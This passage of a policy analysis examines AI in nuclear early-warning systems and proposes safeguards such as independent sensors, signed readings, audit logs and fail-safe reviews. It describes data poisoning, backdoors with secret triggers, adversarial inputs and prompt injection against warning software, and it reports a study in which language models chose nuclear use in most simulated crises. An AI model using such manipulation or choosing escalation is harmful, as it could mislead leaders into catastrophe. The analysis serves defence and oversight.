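US early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. An undated memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, but doesn't specify which sensors or methods.

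Two projects suggest what may come next. In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss.

The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, nevertheless judge that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They say the Pentagon's priorities for AI are planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. That is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysis also shapes how leaders interpret a warning. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo was being used for ordinary intelligence work, and its error nearly caused a confrontation between two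 nuclear powers.

| Country | What officials have said | What analysts report or infer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detection and tracking are semi-automated, and the military is exploring AI to combine data | Simple AI already works in some sensors, and AI will help merge satellite and radar data |
| China | It is building up strategic early warning, with few details | Radars and other warning platforms use AI, and a model may combine their data |
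| Russia | Very little about AI in warning | Parts of the system have been automated since Soviet times, but current use of machine learning is unclear |

The Chinese entries in the last column rest on technical papers, media and industry reports. Russia is harder still to assess. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Soviet satellite system of 1983 as partially automated, but this doesn't show what Russia uses today. Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, doesn't show this either, because it concerns retaliation and predates modern machine learning. Russia has few working satellites and so has a motive to get more out of poor data, but this is weak evidence that it has done so.

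### The case for AI

Supporters expect AI to distinguish missiles from harmless objects more reliably. Northrop's software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi adds that AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or find patterns in sensor data that indicate a malfunction. Detecting malfunctions this way might have helped in June 1980, when a failing chip put random numbers into missile counts.

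Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They identified greater confidence in warnings as one of the main opportunities. Some Chinese experts agree. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report which argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when nuclear powers distrust each other and cannot guess each other's intentions.

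The benefit of using AI could be large. In the earlier illustration without an adversary, about 1% of missile alarms are true. If AI cut false alarms to a tenth without missing more attacks, about 9% would be true.

But those false alarms come from noise, such as sunlight and space debris. If an adversary also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of faking an alarm, the same improvement raises the share of true alarms only from about 0.09% to 0.10%. Making a system much better at rejecting noise may do little to make it harder to deceive.

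Supporters also hope that faster processing will give leaders more time to decide. Analysts may struggle to get through all the satellite and radar data in a crisis, and software could find the important signals sooner. However, a radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, and software can't change that. If AI saves two minutes on the satellite data, leaders learn of a possible attack two minutes sooner, but radar confirmation comes no earlier. They gain time to decide only if they are willing to wait for that confirmation.

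### The case against

Nobody has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so a model can't learn from examples of one. Su and colleagues report a common concern that models have few nuclear crises to train on. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

Simulated attacks can only partly fill the gap. If a model recognised all 300 attacks in a test, testers could be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of similar attacks. They still would not know how it handles attacks that the test's designers had not thought of, which an adversary has good reason to plan.

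This objection applies more to judging what a launch means than to detecting one. Missile tests and space flights give AI systems many real launches to learn from. But deciding whether a launch is an attack, as officers had to do with the Soviet missiles of March 1980, requires political and military context, which Agahi says AI systems may lack.

Critics also fear manipulation. The Federation of American Scientists' memo warns that poisoned training data and altered code could plant backdoors, and that adversarial inputs or prompt injection could distort the analysis of warnings once the system is in use. Experiments have demonstrated each method on other kinds of AI, but no public experiment has tested them on a missile-warning system.

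A fault-finding program would itself be a target, because an attacker who made a true warning look like a sensor malfunction would get the warning dismissed. Even with no attacker involved, the program in the hospital experiment misclassified most real emergencies as attacks.

Errors are harder to correct when an AI system is opaque. Su and colleagues cite the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who argues that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems would make people doubt the system's decisions in an emergency. Such doubt can be as harmful as misplaced trust, because leaders who know that someone may have tampered with the data might ignore a true warning. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which players had less confidence in AI decision aids than in human advisers, and it warns that attackers can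 cause paralysis by poisoning data.

That exercise took place before most officials had used a modern chatbot, and the West Point cadets tested in 2025 followed AI and human advice about equally often. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that officers today would be too sceptical of AI, but it does show that designers can't assume the error will always be to trust AI too much.

A different objection would apply even if the AI were never wrong. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin (2026) argue that AI can overwhelm leaders with information faster than they can digest it. In their hypothetical exercise, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and the danger comes from a worried official interpreting the movement as a possible sign of preparation.

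They support this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults, who considered an imaginary war with Iran that the United States could win on the ground. One group could choose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. Another group could choose a strike that would kill 2 million, and 27.6% still preferred it. When participants saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using either rose to 40%.

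The participants had accurate casualty estimates, so better data would not have changed the result, but changing the list of options did. They were members of the public answering a survey about starting a nuclear strike, not officers responding to a warning. The finding is relevant to attack warning mainly because software that summarises a crisis also determines what appears side by side.

Faster systems could also remove delays that help prevent war. At a meeting of more than 60 specialists, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist argued that slow human channels, such as diplomacy, restrain escalation. This is compatible with the argument for using AI to give leaders more time. The disagreement is about whether leaders would use the minutes saved to check the warning or come under pressure to act within them.

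On present evidence, AI could reasonably help operators sort detections, but an AI verdict should not count as confirmation of an attack. The case for AI is strongest when it works on one sensor's data and people can still see what each sensor detected. Using a single model to combine all the data into one verdict is the hardest to justify, because there are no real attacks to train it on and its failure would affect every source at once.

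### Nine safeguards against an attacker who knows them

Each verdict below assumes that the attacker knows about the safeguard and that AI does part of the work in the chain.

| Safeguard | Failure it stopped or limited | What it assumes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | The false attacks of November 1979 and June 1980 | One fault or attacker cannot affect both types of sensor | Carries over |
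| Access to raw data | The same false attacks, which entered after the sensors | The readings are genuine and people can interpret them | Needs change |
| Separate test and live systems | Test data appearing as a real attack | Test data can reach the live system only as messages | Needs change |
| Stated confidence | Escalation on 6 June 1980 | Whoever states it has separate evidence | Needs change |
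| Reversible posture changes | False alarms leading to steps that nobody could undo | Other countries will not misread the change | Carries over |
| A second person | SAC's alert of 3 June 1980, after a call to NORAD | The second person sees different evidence | Needs change |
| A cancellation path | Japan's false earthquake warning of 2026, after eight minutes | The correction reaches everyone who might act | Needs change |
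| Notification between states | Possibly a repeat in 1999 of the Norwegian rocket alarm | The notice is honest and reaches the operators | Carries over |
| Exercises with planted errors | No documented missile alarm | Staff act in an emergency as they did in the exercise | Unproven |

### Sensors and raw data

When satellites and radar must agree, an attacker has to fake the same missiles on both, at matching times and places. Knowing this rule doesn't make the deception much easier, though disabling either type of sensor would still delay confirmation.

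AI preserves this protection only if each sensor type has its own software and reports its own result. Otherwise, very convincing infrared data could outweigh a radar that has detected nothing. Separate models could still share a blind spot if they were trained on the same simulated attacks, so developers would have to vary the simulations as well as the sensors.

People identified the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 by checking the raw data, which were unaffected because the errors arose later in the warning process. This check still works against an attacker who alters an AI summary, but it works less well if there is too much data to read without AI. Handling that much data is one of the main reasons for adding AI.

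One remedy is to keep running an older, fixed-rule detector on the same readings and show its result beside the model's. A small perturbation designed to fool a neural network might not affect that detector, just as a physics-based weather model might not produce GenCast's false storm. Nobody has published a test of this for missile sensors. A replayed radar pulse that imitates a real missile would probably fool both detectors, and only a different kind of sensor could expose it.

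### Test data, confidence and second opinions

NORAD moved its tests out of Cheyenne Mountain so that simulated missiles could no longer reach live screens. Physical separation isn't enough to protect a warning system that uses machine learning. There are no real attacks to learn from, so developers have to train the model on simulated ones before installing it in the live system. Someone who corrupts the simulations can therefore change how the live system behaves without sending it any false messages.

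Developers should protect training data as carefully as live data, and a separate team should test each new version on cases the developers have never seen. These tests would catch many ordinary errors, though probably not a backdoor with a secret trigger.

NORAD said it had no confidence in the false displays of 6 June 1980, and this was useful because its officers were looking at different data from SAC's. A model's confidence score does not provide an independent check on the model's output.

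Officers should state their confidence separately for each sensor type and name the evidence behind it. A high AI score alone should not raise that confidence. A second person has to examine the sensor data before seeing the AI's conclusion.

### Moving forces and calling off an alarm

Reversible steps, such as starting bomber engines that crews can shut down again, limit the damage from a false alarm whether a failed chip or a manipulated model caused it. But they also give an attacker a reason to cause false alarms, because repeated alerts would tire the crews, reveal how US forces respond and alarm other countries. The 1980 rule requiring direct sensor data before forces move makes such alerts harder to cause, but it would stop being effective if an AI's interpretation counted as sensor data.

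If language models have turned an alarm into summaries and briefings, a cancellation now has to reach those texts too, because each can keep circulating after the original alarm is gone. In Baltimore County, an alarm was passed on by word of mouth without its cancellation, and software can repeat that error many times a minute.

A warning centre could give each alarm a permanent number and require that number on every text based on the alarm. Cancelling the alarm would then mark those texts as false, and the centre could ask recipients to acknowledge the correction.

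### Notices and exercises

Advance notice of a rocket launch still helps if operators compare the flight with the announced path. AI could weaken this check if engineers let a model lower its threat estimate based on these notices. A false notice might then suppress a true alarm, so operators should use notices to interpret a detection but never to delete one.

Wehsener and colleagues also recommend hotlines and more secure communication between governments in a crisis. A hotline lets one side ask the other about an unexpected launch. The answer could be false, because a country that had launched an attack would deny it, but an honest answer could quickly clear up an accident.

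Exercises could show whether staff notice the AI's errors, including missing alarms, which most experiments on automation bias leave out. Trainers could hide a routine foreign launch from the AI's display while leaving it in the sensor data, and time how long operators take to notice. A separate team would have to keep monitoring the complete data. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends testing operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, while simulating attacks on the AI.

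If operators caught all 30 planted errors, this would show with about 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of errors like those. It wouldn't show how they would handle a new kind of attack. Patriot crews kept making similar mistakes in situations they had not trained for.

Exercises also carry risks. Test data caused the alert of November 1979, and Hawaii's false missile alert began with a drill. If planted alarms are common, an officer will reasonably guess that the next alarm is planted too, and an attacker could time a real attack to exploit that assumption. Trainers can reduce this risk by planting false attacks only in a separate simulator and limiting tests on the live system to harmless omissions.

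### Signatures, records and limits on suppliers

Digital signatures would let officers verify where a warning came from. Each sensor would use a secret key to sign every reading, along with the time, the sensor's identity and a running number. A receiver with the matching public key could detect a changed reading and use the time and running number to spot an old one that had been resent. An attacker who altered a message could recalculate NORAD's 1980 check numbers to match, but couldn't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

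Each later step would sign its own output and list the readings it used. An officer who received the final warning could then trace it back to the sensors. For the report on the Chinese ship, this record would have shown that the claim about the cargo came from a chatbot.

A signature shows who sent a reading, but not whether the reading is true. A radar that receives a false echo will sign it like any other. An attacker might also steal a key, or damage signatures to get true readings rejected. The software should therefore show officers data with invalid signatures, clearly marked, instead of discarding it.

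The second addition is a record of every step the AI takes. It should contain the input, the model version, its settings, its output and what each officer saw. If the system uses random numbers, as GenCast does, the record must include those too, or investigators won't be able to repeat the result. Each entry can include a code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone later changes an entry, it will no longer match the code in the next one.

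A complete record would help officers establish what caused a false alarm and whether someone had forged it. NORAD never fully established the cause of its November 1979 false alarm. The record would help less during the alarm itself, when nobody has time to read it, and it could show what a model did without explaining why.

The third addition is a limit on how many sources depend on the same supplier or model. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a way to deceive any one model. If satellites and radar use different models, and success against one does not help against the other, the chance of deceiving both is 1%. If they share a model, it could be as high as 10%. Models from different companies may still have learned from the same data, so a method that deceives one may also work on the other.

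Commercial firms drive most advances in AI, so a warning centre may have few suppliers to choose from. Using several suppliers also gives an attacker more companies to infiltrate, which matters if compromising any one of them can block confirmation. At a minimum, a failure at one supplier should not be enough to cause a false confirmation of an attack. Engineers can test this by replacing all output from one supplier's systems with false data and checking whether the warning system reports a confirmed attack.

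### What governments have promised

Public debate has focused on whether AI might launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that this fear draws attention from more realistic threats. It discusses a King's College London study in which language models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That study tested how models act when given the power to decide, which is a separate problem from a human decision-maker receiving false information. Official promises similarly emphasize the launch decision.

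| Commitment | What humans must control | Does it cover warning data? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, on a natural reading |
| France and Britain, long-standing policy | Actions critical to "informing and executing" their decisions | Yes, on a natural reading |
| China and the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
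| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | No |
| Chinese arms control paper, November 2025 | "Relevant weapon systems" | Unclear |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Depends on what a state includes in those systems |

The word "informing" makes a large difference because a promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons leaves a government free to automate everything that leads up to it. The American and French–British wording also covers actions that inform the decision, which should include assessing a warning. However, Saalman notes that the Trump administration had not issued its own nuclear posture review in 2025, which makes it hard to tell whether US policy has changed. China's 2025 paper returned to a broader phrase that does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons.

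Scharre and Depp call the 2024 agreement between China and the United States a valuable first step. Chatham House suggests extending it to every nuclear-armed state, or having leaders make the same promise individually. Either would reduce the risk of an automated launch but leave the warning chain unchanged.

In the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. They also express concern about intrusion, misleading outputs and distorted decisions. But their most specific request is for nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself. They do not ask for checks on the origin or accuracy of warning data.

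Countries also define nuclear command, control and communications differently. According to Su and colleagues, the US definition includes situational awareness, while China's mainly covers the software for its technical command systems. Two governments could therefore agree to the same wording but disagree about whether it applies to an early-warning radar.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state opposed it or abstained. Assembly resolutions are not binding, so one that the main nuclear powers reject has little direct effect on their warning systems. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* likewise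 describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The resolution did put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

Even a promise that clearly covers warning data may achieve little if it requires only that a person be involved, because an officer who spends ten seconds approving an AI's false verdict would meet that requirement. Shaw and colleagues started their study out of concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, since technology can corrupt the information that person relies on. A stronger promise would specify what the person must be able to see, such as the separate results from satellites and radar.

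### Fail-safe reviews

Governments could check these details through fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to prevent the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for new reviews that account for AI. It argues that older reviews relied on three assumptions that AI may undermine: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can adequately test the technology.

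Of the measures proposed so far, such reviews suit warning data best because they can examine the whole chain instead of only the final decision. Reviewers could trace a sample warning back to its sensors, replace one source with false data and see who notices. They could also look for AI in tools that nobody labels nuclear, such as those that summarise intelligence for the people assessing an alarm.

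A country would also benefit from reviewing its own system whether or not its rivals did the same. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' memo points out that countries may have no way to verify each other's promises of human control over nuclear weapons. Governments could announce that they had carried out a review, and share some general lessons, without revealing secret weaknesses.

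Independent review would be hard, though, because an outside reviewer would need to understand both nuclear operations and AI. Participants at the Federation's 2026 meeting said that policymakers and AI developers often lack each other's knowledge. The meeting's report proposes regular exchanges, a special testing regime that covers deliberate attacks, and a system for reporting incidents.

A review every few years suits equipment that changes slowly, but developers may update an AI model every few months, and a new version can fail in ways the old one did not. Governments would have to repeat at least the attack tests whenever a model, its training data or its supplier changed, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one failed.
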